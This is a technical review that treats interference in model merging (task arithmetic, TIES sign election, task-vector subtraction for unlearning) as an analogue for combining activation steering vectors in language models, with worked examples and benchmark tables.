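# Interference in Model Merging as an Analogue for Combining Steering Vectors

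## Background: adding vectors to weights and to activations

Model merging and activation steering both change what a trained neural network does by adding vectors (lists of numbers). Merging adds them to the weights, the numbers that are set in training and then stay the same for every input. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds vectors to the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes for each input. Both methods let a practitioner combine several changes by adding several vectors, but the changes tend to weaken or distort one another as their number grows. Researchers on merging have named many causes of this loss and proposed a repair for most of them. The list for steering is much shorter, which raises the question of whether steering researchers can borrow from the work on merging.

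### Weights, fine-tuning and task vectors

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Its weights, several billion numbers in a mid-sized model, fill the matrices by which each layer multiplies its input. Developers first train the model on a very large and general body of text. Often they then fine-tune it: they continue the training on a smaller set of examples, such as legal questions with good answers, and the weights shift a little. Write θ₀ for the original weights, strung out into one long list, and θₜ for the weights after fine-tuning on task t. The task vector is the difference:

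τₜ = θₜ − θ₀

Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, gives the standard recipe for combining such vectors, which is to add them all to the original weights. In its general form the merged model is

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each λ is a scaling coefficient. A value of 1 adds the whole task vector, 0.3 adds three tenths of it, and a negative value subtracts it. For example, a developer can make a model less toxic by fine-tuning a copy on toxic text and subtracting that copy's task vector from the original. In Crisostomi's formula all tasks share one λ, and the practitioner picks the value that performs best on held-out data. Researchers call this adding, subtracting and scaling "task arithmetic", and the first experiments with it produced working multi-task models. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) lists analogy as a further operation. With analogy, one can estimate a vector for summarising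 legal texts by taking the vector for summarising news, subtracting the one for classifying news, and adding the one for classifying legal texts.

Two networks with the same behaviour may have entirely different weights, because the hidden units of a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes. Averaging the weights of such networks mixes unrelated units. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that a common ancestor removes this problem, because models that start from the same weights keep the same order of units, and fine-tuning usually moves them only a short way. It also cites a result that, if the loss (the error that training minimises) is smooth enough, the averaged model's loss exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most a constant times the squared distance between the models. This bound concerns a single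 loss, so it does not guarantee that the average of a legal model and a medical model will be good at both law and medicine.

Many fine-tuned models come as LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") adapters, which keep the original weight matrix W frozen and train only a small correction. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the correction as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they have 131,072 entries. This saves parameters but limits BA to changing the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. For a LoRA model, the task vector is BA in each adapted layer and zero everywhere else.

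### Activations and steering vectors

Current language models are transformers, stacks of similar layers. Each token has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes one layer as two additions. An attention block gathers information from other tokens and adds its result x_attn to the stream x. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately and adds its own result. This description leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the stream between these operations. Because the blocks write to the stream by addition, a vector from outside the model can be added in the same way. A vector added at layer 16 enters the stream just as that layer's output does, and all later layers read it.

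A steering vector is a vector that somebody adds in this way to change the model's behaviour. The usual method of finding one compares the model with itself. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, took 36 traits of writing style, such as a formal tone or the use of emojis, and had a model answer everyday questions, once under instructions to show the trait and once under instructions to avoid it. They averaged the activations at a given layer over all tokens of the answers in each group, and subtracted:

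v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

To steer, they replaced the activation h of each token by

h′ = h + αv

where α is again a scaling coefficient. Its value matters a good deal, since a small α leaves the style unchanged and a large one produces incoherent text. Subbiah and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 5 at two candidate layers, refined the best of them in steps of 0.1, and kept the setting with the strongest trait among those that a judge model scored at 75 or more out of 100 for coherence. There are other sources of steering vectors. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, also describe vectors that researchers train by optimisation, and vectors from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into more interpretable features.

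For several traits the most natural extension, as Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, put it, is to add all the vectors:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

This is the formula of the merged model with h in place of θ₀, v in place of τ and α in place of λ. A steering vector is much smaller than a full task vector, however, because it has one entry for each coordinate of the residual stream (a few thousand) rather than one for each weight in the model.

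Here, "task vector" always means a difference between two sets of weights. The term has another meaning in work on in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt and its weights don't change. In that work, a task vector is a vector among the model's activations that represents the task, as in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025). That kind of task vector is much closer to a steering vector.

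### Interference, non-additivity and the angle between vectors

Interference occurs when adding one vector reduces or changes the effect of another. In merging, this typically means that the merged model is less accurate on a task than the model fine-tuned for that task. In steering, it typically means that a vector produces a weaker trait than it does alone. Non-additivity, a narrower notion, is the difference between the joint effect of two vectors and the sum of their separate effects.

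Interference can occur without non-additivity. Suppose a judge rates the formality of a model's emails at 40 out of 100 without steering, 70 with a formality vector alone, and 30 with an emoji vector alone. The separate effects are +30 and −10, so addition predicts a score of 60 with both vectors. If the score is 60, there is interference, because the emails are less formal than with the formality vector alone, but the effects are additive. If the score is 45, the separate effects do not explain the further 15-point drop, which must come from the way the network processes the sum of the vectors. The vectors always add exactly, but the later layers are nonlinear and may respond to the sum in a way that neither vector alone would reveal. Merging is more complicated because it changes many layers at once, and each changed layer receives its input from other changed layers.

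The most common warning sign of interference between two vectors is a cosine similarity far from 0. Cosine similarity is the vectors' dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle, and −1 for opposites. Let u = (1, 0). If v = (0, 1), the cosine is 0 and the sum is (1, 1), which still extends 1 unit along u. If v = (−0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, the cosine is −0.6 and the sum is (0.4, 0.8), which extends only 0.4 units along u. If v = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the sum extends 1.6 units along u, so the trait u represents may come out much stronger than intended.

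Real steering vectors show both patterns. In Llama-3.2-3B, Ghasemi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. Both values are large, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine very close to 0. They also found, for a different set of traits in the same model, that the longest vector at one layer was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two vectors with a cosine of −0.45 differed that much in length and were added without rescaling, the longer would more than cancel the shorter, moving the model away from the shorter vector's trait.

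The angle between steering vectors does not fully explain how well they combine. Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of combining up to four vectors, and trait expression fell with every method as they added more. Two of the methods average the vectors, which halves each vector's contribution when there are two, so some of the loss with those methods is dilution. Dilution does not explain the loss when they made the vectors orthogonal and then summed them at full strength. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that pairs of vectors combine well when they are nearly orthogonal and less reliably as their cosine similarity rises, but it also describes earlier results on adding vectors as mixed, with no study that isolates the cause.

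### Many named causes in merging, few in steering

Research on merging, by contrast, has proposed specific causes of interference and ways to repair it. Crisostomi traces the loss in plain task arithmetic to very small entries, which contribute noise, and entries with opposite signs, which cancel. The best-known repair removes the small entries and chooses a single sign where signs conflict. *CrossMean* (2026) lists other approaches, including thinning out each task vector before the sum, marking which weights each task needs, and fine-tuning in a way that keeps the network close to linear so that task vectors disturb one another less. Other researchers look for the conflict in whole directions, and *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) cites work on the overlap between singular vectors (the main directions along which a weight matrix changes) as well as work that corrects the merged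 model's internal representations afterwards. The success of a repair doesn't prove the diagnosis behind it, because a method can raise a benchmark score for reasons other than the one its inventors give.

For steering vectors, Ghasemi and colleagues identify cancellation and unequal lengths as problems. They propose rotating the activation within a subspace shared by all the traits instead of adding vectors to it. They also cite methods that train a classifier or a gate to combine the traits, but these need new training whenever the set of traits changes. Ostermann and colleagues still list interference between non-orthogonal directions as an open problem in the field.

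### Surveys that treat the two operations as one

The survey by Zhang and colleagues puts both operations in one class, "vector arithmetic", with a single rule, z + αv, where z may be a hidden state or a set of parameters. For parameters, they identify the steering vector with the task vector of model merging. The grouping rests on the assumption that concepts and skills correspond to directions, so that a step in the right direction produces more of the concept. They conclude that steps along orthogonal directions combine well, but that when directions overlap, a step along one has side effects on another. They call this geometric interference and treat it as a weakness of both operations. But their assumption is about the model's representation space, and the shared formula is no evidence that directions in weight space behave the same way.

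Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering should count as a form of model adaptation, alongside fine-tuning and prompting. They compare the three on criteria such as reliability, reversibility and composability, which is whether several adaptations can be combined without harm. They rate steering as neutral on composability, meaning that the evidence is mixed or thin. Part of the evidence they cite in its favour is Ilharco and colleagues' finding that task vectors can be added together. But those task vectors are differences between weights, so the finding supports steering only if it carries over to activations, which needs testing.

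Xu and colleagues make the most concrete case for putting fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors in one category. A linear layer multiplies its input by W and adds a constant vector b, the bias. Fine-tuning changes W and b, LoRA changes only W, and a steering vector amounts to a change in b. To see whether the three methods behave alike, Xu and colleagues varied the strength of each in two models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured the model's preference for the target concept and its ability to produce a coherent and valid answer. The curves had much the same shape for every method. Preference rose almost linearly at first and then flattened, while the ability to answer was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to activations leaving the region the model learned to handle in training. If they are right, a second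 vector may do harm just by pushing the activation further out, whatever its angle to the first. However, these experiments scaled one intervention at a time, so they do not establish what happens when interventions are added together.

Most other papers that mention both operations make weaker claims. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) reviews them under one heading on composition but doesn't relate them further. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes an activation update as a rank-1 LoRA update confined to a single direction. *First-Order Steering* (2026) goes further and computes steering vectors from rules for merging weights, using an argument that holds to first order, for small scaling coefficients.

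## Benchmark experiments on adding and subtracting task vectors

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) introduced task vectors and tested addition, subtraction and analogy. Later papers on merging still run the addition and subtraction tests in much the same form, so the measures chosen in that paper have shaped what the field counts as interference.

### Adding vectors

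Most of the experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images with short texts. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a text for each possible class and choosing the closest match. A new task therefore requires only new class names, so every fine-tuned copy has the same number and arrangement of weights as the original. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy on each of eight image classification tasks: car models, textures, traffic signs, scenes, handwritten digits, house numbers, and two collections of satellite images.

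Because some of these tasks are harder than others, each score is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by the accuracy of the copy fine-tuned for it. A score of 100% means that the merged model matches that copy. Sums of two task vectors scored 98.9% on average, and the sum of all eight scored 91.2%. A single model trained on all eight datasets together reached 99.4%. One set of weights can therefore hold all eight skills at nearly full accuracy, so the merged model's shortfall comes from adding up the results of separate training runs.

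Shared scaling coefficients from 0 to 1 were tested on held-out data in steps of 0.05. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 were close to optimal in many cases, although the best value varied considerably between combinations. Adding eight vectors therefore often means adding about a third to a half of each. Part of the loss may come from applying each vector at reduced strength, and separating that part from interference would require a comparison with each vector alone at the same coefficient.

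Addition also worked for language models, though less evenly. Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six public versions of T5, a text-to-text model, that other people had fine-tuned for tasks such as summarising news and answering questions. Pairs of their task vectors scored 96.7% on average, and some merged models beat the specialists. In another experiment, they took T5 models fine-tuned on four text-classification tasks and searched 427 public checkpoints for a vector that would help each one. The best choices raised the average score only slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6, but this shows that adding a second vector need not do harm.

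### Why the sums worked

Ilharco and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the CLIP task vectors and found most pairs close to orthogonal. The exceptions were related tasks, with higher similarity among the vectors for handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs (which often carry numbers), and between the two for satellite images. The researchers speculated that near-orthogonality lets the vectors combine with little interference.

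This is a plausible account, but the cosines are weak evidence for it, because random directions in such a large space are nearly orthogonal anyway. Adding the eight mostly orthogonal vectors together still caused an accuracy loss of almost 9%. A higher cosine is also not always harmful, since adding the vector for handwritten digits can improve accuracy on house numbers. Even when two weight changes are orthogonal, the network may not process them independently. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) instead proposes a condition on the network's outputs, called weight disentanglement.

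Crisostomi relates task vectors to gradients, the directions in which a small change of the weights alters the loss fastest. Suppose that fine-tuning on task t consisted of a single step of gradient descent over the whole dataset, with step size η. Then

τₜ = −η∇Lₜ(θ₀)

where Lₜ is the loss on task t. The sum of the task vectors would be −η∇(L₁ + L₂ + …), which is exactly one step of joint training on all the tasks. Real fine-tuning takes many steps. After the first, each copy computes its gradient at a different point in weight space, and the sum drifts away from what joint training would have done.

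If so, longer fine-tuning should make models better at their own tasks but harder to merge. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports this pattern. Image classifiers averaged 88.4% on their own tasks after 256 training steps and 90.0% after 2,048, but merging the 256-step versions by task arithmetic gave about 3% higher accuracy. Over the same interval, text models improved from 78.2% to 81.9% on their own tasks, while the accuracy of the merged models fell by at least 2.4% with every merging method tested. The accuracy lost in merging therefore depends on how the original models were trained as well as on which tasks they cover.

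### Merging more models

As more models are merged, average accuracy can rise or fall depending on which tasks are included. Ilharco and colleagues plotted both averages. Accuracy across all eight tasks rose with the number of vectors, because each new vector covered a task that the model had previously handled without one. Accuracy across only the tasks whose vectors were in the sum fell further behind that of models fine-tuned on single tasks as more vectors were added. Only the second average measures how well the merged model retains each skill when it is combined with others.

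Large experiments on language models mostly report the first kind. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained nine specialists, in fields such as algebra, chemistry and code, from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They evaluated 10,866 models and averaged the loss over all nine fields. For k merged specialists it followed

L(k) = L∞ + A/(k + b)

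where L∞ is the level at which the loss settles, A sets the size of the improvement still available, and b is a small correction. Larger base models had a lower L∞, and for all sizes most of the gain had arrived by about five specialists. The formula describes diminishing benefits, not growing damage. With k = 1, each model faces eight fields for which it has no training, so it is hardly surprising that the average improves as the merge covers more of them. A physics specialist could lose much of its advantage in physics while this average went on getting better.

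The gains are smaller for models not trained for merging. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and merged between two and twelve at a time. Plain task arithmetic improved the average score on sixteen general benchmarks as more versions were merged, but generally by less than 1%. They did not test whether the merged models kept each version's speciality, so some could have been lost without this showing in the average.

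Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, found a plateau with two methods that search for good combinations of LoRA adapters. On a test of commonsense questions, one method scored 64.5 with two adapters, 70.4 with four, 71.1 with six and 69.9 with ten. They explain the plateau by the variance of the merged update. If n updates have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, their equal-weight average has variance

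σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

which approaches σ²ρ as n grows. Each further model changes the average less than the one before. But the formula concerns the spread of the weights, not accuracy, and much of what it describes is dilution: if the updates are uncorrelated, their average shrinks towards zero and the merged model drifts back towards the original.

In the same experiments, merging improved performance on one physics test. A Gemma-2-2B model with only the physics adapter scored 50.6, while a merge with the chemistry and biology adapters scored 56.7. Adding the finance and medicine adapters lowered the score to 55.2, still well above that of the physics adapter alone. The fields probably had enough in common, in content or answer format, for each adapter to help with the others' questions.

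*Navigating the Accuracy-Size Trade-Off with Flexible Model Merging* (2025) reports that when the merged model was the size of a single network, accuracy fell by more than 16.5% as the number of tasks rose, even with TIES, a method designed to reduce interference. When the deployed model was allowed four tenths of a network per task, accuracy fell by less than 5%. Keeping some parts of the models separate thus avoids much of the loss, but it gives up the compactness that makes merging attractive.

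### What accuracy on separate tasks can measure

The addition benchmark tests a merged model on each task's own images. It measures how well the model recognises traffic signs when shown traffic signs and textures when shown textures, and how far its average accuracy falls below that of the specialist models. This is useful because a practitioner who wants one model for eight tasks will use it this way.

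An average of 91.2% could result from small changes throughout the network or from a conflict in one layer, and the cause could be task vector entries that cancel each other or a badly chosen coefficient. The average alone can't distinguish these explanations, so an experimenter has to change one suspected cause and hold the others fixed.

The benchmark also does not test two skills at the same time. No image requires the model to identify both a digit and a type of landscape, so two task vectors could pass by affecting different inputs. People who combine steering vectors usually want both behaviours in the same output, such as an email that is formal and concise, and both vectors act on every token of it. A score of 98.9% for pairs of classification tasks is therefore poor evidence that two behaviours will appear together, whether the vectors change weights or activations.

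### Subtracting vectors

Subtraction needs a different test from addition. General damage to a model lowers its score on the target task, which counts as failure after an addition but can look like success after a subtraction, where a low score is the goal. A low target score therefore counts as success only if the model still performs well on an unrelated control task.

Ilharco and colleagues used ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, as the control for CLIP. For language, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, subtracted the resulting vector, and classified 1,000 generated texts for toxicity. The control was perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary prose. They compared subtraction with adding a random vector of the same size, and with gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the target data.

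| Model | Average accuracy on eight target tasks | ImageNet accuracy | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector added | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

*Results for the largest CLIP model (accuracy columns) and GPT-2 Large (toxicity and perplexity), from Ilharco and colleagues.*

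Gradient ascent performs best in both comparisons if the control columns are ignored. It removed every toxic text, but the resulting model could no longer predict ordinary English. Subtracting the task vector lowered target accuracy by 45.8 points and cut toxic output to a sixth, with little change in either control. A random vector of the same size had little effect on the targets, so the size of the change alone does not explain these reductions.

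The losses on the controls are small partly because the procedure limits them. For image tasks, Ilharco and colleagues chose the largest coefficient, up to 1, that kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. For GPT-2, they chose the largest coefficient that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original, and the reported model is exactly at that limit. The informative result is therefore how much of the target the subtraction removes within these limits. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) still uses the 95% rule.

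The effect of subtraction also varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, but accuracy on scenes fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Subtraction worked best where fine-tuning had improved the model most. This limits its use against unwanted behaviour, because fine-tuning adds little when a model already shows the behaviour strongly, and the resulting vector gives a less clear direction to reverse. After subtraction, the model must still carry information about which digit it is shown, because guessing among ten digits would give about 10% accuracy rather than 2.7%.

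Ilharco and colleagues used a task analogy to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data. They took the vector for sentiment in Amazon reviews, added one for predicting Yelp text and subtracted one for predicting Amazon text. The smallest T5 model reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.6% after fine-tuning on Amazon alone and 91.1% after fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews. For the largest model, the analogy improved on Amazon fine-tuning by only 0.1 points.

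### Subtraction in later models

Researchers now use subtraction mainly for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. *Unmerge* (2026) describes applying the method used for toxic text to the material to be forgotten. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning in language models, considers the method effective in theory when the forgotten task is irrelevant to the retained ones or contradicts them. This excludes the common case in which the forgotten and retained tasks draw on the same knowledge. According to *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), a single subtraction harms a language model less than gradient ascent does, but the damage accumulates over successive requests to forget.

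In the most detailed recent test, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, subtracted skills from a robot-control model. The model, built around a small Qwen2.5 language model, turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and it had learned ten skills, such as opening a drawer. After each subtraction, they tested the target skill and used the other nine as controls. With a coefficient of 1, five skills largely disappeared while the controls kept more than half their success rate on average. Three skills resisted removal, and subtracting either of the remaining two made the robot fail at everything.

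They then tuned the coefficient for the five removable skills and tested them from new starting positions. Success on all five targets stayed at 0%, but the control tasks kept only 52% of their original success on average, and every subtraction seriously harmed at least one of them. For one subtracted skill, the controls kept just 4%. Testing only one control task could easily have missed this damage or greatly overstated it, depending on the skill chosen. The average cosine between task vectors did not explain the differences.

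Subtracting several skills together was worse. With two, Wang, Guo and colleagues reduced each coefficient to about 0.71 to keep the total change roughly constant, but success on the controls still fell to 10%. With three or more, the robot failed at every skill. They also made two of the vectors orthogonal before subtracting them. At full strength the model still collapsed. At half strength it kept the control skill only because it also partly kept the target skills, which had success rates of 15 to 40%.

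*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports a result more favourable to orthogonality. Its method adds a penalty during fine-tuning that makes the task vectors closer to orthogonal. In one test on the largest CLIP model, this lowered target accuracy by a further 10.18 points without harming ImageNet accuracy. But the penalty also changes how the model learns each task, so the improvement may not come from the angle. In the robot experiment, which changed the angle after training, making the vectors orthogonal was not enough.

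## Controlled experiments on trimming, sign election and random dropping

In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) identified two causes of the accuracy lost in merging and built a method that addresses one with trimming and the other with sign election. They then removed or altered the method's steps one at a time. Later that year, in *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced DARE, which randomly drops most of each task vector before merging.

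### Redundant changes and opposite signs

The first proposed cause is redundancy. Fine-tuning changes many weights that hardly affect performance on the task. Suppose one model raises a weight by 0.7 because its task needs the change, while another lowers it by 0.05 with little effect on its own task. The average is 0.325, less than half of what the first task needs. The second proposed cause is sign conflict. If one model raises a weight by 0.9 and the other lowers it by 0.6, the average is 0.15, which is of little use to either. *Resolving Interference When Merging Models*, a set of slides by the same researchers, compares merging to a vote on each weight in which models may disagree or abstain, though a plain average counts every abstention as a vote for zero.

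Redundancy in this sense does harm mainly when averaging divides the sum by the number of models. The sum of 0.7 and −0.05 is 0.65, so adding the vectors at full strength would leave the important change almost intact. Opposite signs, however, cancel in both sums and averages.

To test whether small entries can be dropped, Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned T0-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, on eleven tasks such as completing sentences and resolving pronouns. They used (IA)³, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns multipliers for some of the model's activations, so the task vector is the change in those multipliers. Keeping only the largest 20% of the entries in each vector gave about the same average performance as keeping all of them. *ComPEFT* (2023) supports this finding with a method that also stores the remaining entries at low precision. The method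 shrank LoRA and (IA)³ updates to between an eighth and a fiftieth of their size, in most cases without reducing performance. Both results concern one model at a time. They show that small entries can be left out of a merge, but not that those entries cause the damage.

Counting sign conflicts is a poor way to measure whether two tasks are incompatible. After trimming the eleven vectors to their largest 20%, Yadav and colleagues found that the share of coordinates with a conflict grew as they went from two vectors to eleven. Chance alone would produce such growth. If each vector kept a random fifth of its entries, with random signs, about 2% of coordinates would contain a conflict with two vectors and 46% with eleven. Ten BERT models fine-tuned on the same task also conflicted about as often as models for different tasks. Yadav and colleagues suspect that a large network can solve a task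 with many different subsets of its weights, so separate training runs may push the same weight in opposite directions. Conflict counts may also add little information beyond the angle between the vectors, since in *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) the cosine similarity alone predicted the average rate of sign agreement to within 2.6 points.

### The TIES procedure

TIES stands for "trim, elect sign and merge". It starts from the task vectors and takes four steps:

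1. Trim each vector: keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign for each coordinate: add up the trimmed entries there and take the sign of the total.
3. Average, in each coordinate, only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign.
4. Multiply the result by a scaling coefficient λ and add it to the original weights.

Sign election picks the sign with the larger total magnitude, so one large positive entry can outweigh two small negative ones. Trimming and sign election both treat each coordinate separately, so the result depends on the basis in which the vectors are written.

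Take two task vectors with four entries each and keep the top half:

| Step | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Vector B | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| A trimmed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B trimmed | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | none |
| TIES result | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Plain mean | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.25 | −0.025 |

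In coordinates 2 and 3, trimming prevents a small entry from diluting a large one. In coordinate 1, sign election prevents cancellation, but only task A benefits. Task B's target is −0.6, and the merged value of 0.9 is further from it than the plain mean of 0.15. Sign election therefore favours one task when signs conflict, and it can help on average only if that task usually gains more than the other loses.

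The TIES result is also about 2.8 times as long as the plain mean. With λ = 1 for both, the TIES merge moves the model much further from its original weights, and it might score better because of the step size alone. A fair comparison has to tune λ separately for each method.

### Comparison with averaging and task arithmetic

Yadav and colleagues ran the comparison on five sets of models: the eleven (IA)³ models, two sizes of T5 with seven language tasks each, and two sizes of CLIP with the eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues used. The scores in the table are averages, not divided by the specialists' accuracy.

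| Method | (IA)³ | T5-base | T5-large | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | CLIP, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.0 | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 63.9 | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 66.4 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Separate specialists | 71.4 | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| Joint training | 73.1 | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |

*Average scores from Yadav and colleagues, with task arithmetic and TIES tuned on validation data.*

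TIES beat tuned task arithmetic every time, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. It also beat Fisher merging and RegMean, which use statistics from the tasks' data. But it closed only a third of the gap between task arithmetic and the specialists for the (IA)³ models, and 7% to 23% of the gap for the others. Either the two named causes account for only a small part of the interference, or the repairs remove only a small part of the interference those causes produce.

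Tuning explains some of the larger differences in the paper. For users without validation data, Yadav and colleagues recommend fixed settings for TIES (k = 20 and λ = 1), which they compared with task arithmetic at a coefficient of 0.4. On the smaller CLIP model, TIES scored 72.4 and task arithmetic 60.4, a difference of 12 points. With both methods tuned, the difference was 3.5 points, so most of the 12 came from a badly chosen coefficient for task arithmetic. On T5-base, TIES scored 69.7 with its fixed settings, more than three points below task arithmetic.

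With T5-large, TIES and task arithmetic both came close to the specialists' accuracy when merging two tasks, but task arithmetic's accuracy fell faster as the number of tasks rose to seven. The best coefficient for task arithmetic fell from 0.9 or 1 with two tasks to 0.5 with seven. The merged models were also tested on six tasks that none of the specialists had trained on. On these, the TIES merge of T5-large averaged 40.4, compared with 36.0 for RegMean, the next best method, and 27.6 for the original model.

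For each of three tasks, Yadav and colleagues merged ten BERT models fine-tuned on that task. These models conflict in sign about as often as models for different tasks, but TIES scored only 0.4 and 0.8 points higher than task arithmetic on two tasks and 0.4 points lower on the third. So frequent sign conflicts don't guarantee that sign election will help much.

### Removing one step at a time

To find out which steps were responsible for the gains, Yadav and colleagues removed each in turn and measured performance on validation data.

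| Version | T5-base | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Full TIES | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| No trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| No sign election | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Average that counts the zeros | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| No tuned scaling (λ = 1) | 72.0 | 65.5 |

For the (IA)³ models, trimming added 0.1 points and sign election added 1.1. If small entries had been an important source of interference, leaving them in should have lowered the score more. In T5-base, each of the two steps added about 1.5 points. The remaining two steps, which affect how large the merged entries are, mattered more in both sets of models. When the average includes zeros, an entry that only one of eleven models kept shrinks to an eleventh of its value, while an entry on which all eleven agree keeps its full size. The benefit of leaving the zeros out fits the idea that averaging dilutes important changes, but it could occur even if small entries and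 opposite signs did no harm.

The effect of scaling is puzzling. Removing it from the (IA)³ merge lowered performance by 5.2 points, but when Yadav and colleagues searched for good default settings on the same eleven models, they found that values of λ from 0.9 to 1.1 worked best, with no difference among them. That range includes λ = 1, which is equivalent to no scaling.

They also measured the merged entries directly. A plain mean shrank entries that were large in only one model, and the shrinkage was greater when the models disagreed on the sign. Trimming and election reversed much of this shrinkage. This confirms that the arithmetic works on real task vectors as it does in the four-entry example, which is expected because averaging only non-zero numbers of the same sign can hardly produce cancellation. The measurement does not show whether the restored entries improve the model's answers.

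### Flipping signs on purpose

In another experiment, Yadav and colleagues tested the effect of flipping signs without merging. For each (IA)³ task vector, they flipped the sign of each of the largest entries with some probability, added the altered vector back to the model, and tested the model on that vector's task. They did this for the largest 20% and 30% of entries, and for the smallest 80% and 70% as a comparison, and averaged over three runs. Performance fell steadily as they flipped more of the large entries. Flipping the small ones made little difference, even though there were more than twice as many of them.

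This supports the decision to ignore small entries when signs conflict. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' claim, made in their slides, that signs matter more than sizes. Flipping an entry of 0.9 moves it by 1.8, while flipping one of 0.05 moves it by 0.1, so the two conditions differ greatly in how far they move the model. Flipping every large entry is close to subtracting the task vector, which Ilharco and colleagues had already done to destroy a model's skill at a task. Setting the large entries to zero, or moving them by the same distance without changing their sign, would have helped separate the effect of direction from that of distance.

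Merging also rarely flips the sign of a large entry. In the worked example, the plain mean reduced 0.9 to 0.15 without changing its sign. The flipping test is most relevant to tasks that lose a sign election, such as task B in coordinate 1, and for them its result is a warning against the method.

### Borrowing the signs of a jointly trained model

In the most informative experiment, Yadav and colleagues replaced the elected signs with those from the task vector of a single (IA)³ model trained on all eleven tasks together. The magnitudes still came from the separate specialists. The merged model's average score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, slightly above the specialists' 71.4 and close to the jointly trained model's 73.1.

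Only the source of the signs changed, so the 5.6-point gain must come from the signs. Electing signs by total magnitude evidently gets enough of them wrong to reduce performance, and using the right signs removes most of the loss in this set of models. This is the paper's strongest evidence that sign errors cause merging loss.

The signs in this experiment come from a joint model that already performs all eleven tasks, and the merge keeps only the specialists' entries whose signs match that model's. This removes some entries on which the specialists agree with one another but not with the joint model. The specialists don't conflict there, so any improvement from removing those entries has nothing to do with cancellation. Using the joint model's signs only where the specialists disagree would show how much of the gain comes from resolving conflicts.

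Merging is also meant to avoid joint training, so Yadav and colleagues tried taking the signs from a joint model trained on only 32 examples per task. When that training started from the original model, the signs raised the merged model's score to just 66.5. When it started from the average of the eleven specialists, the score reached 67.7, less than a quarter of the gain from using a fully trained joint model's signs.

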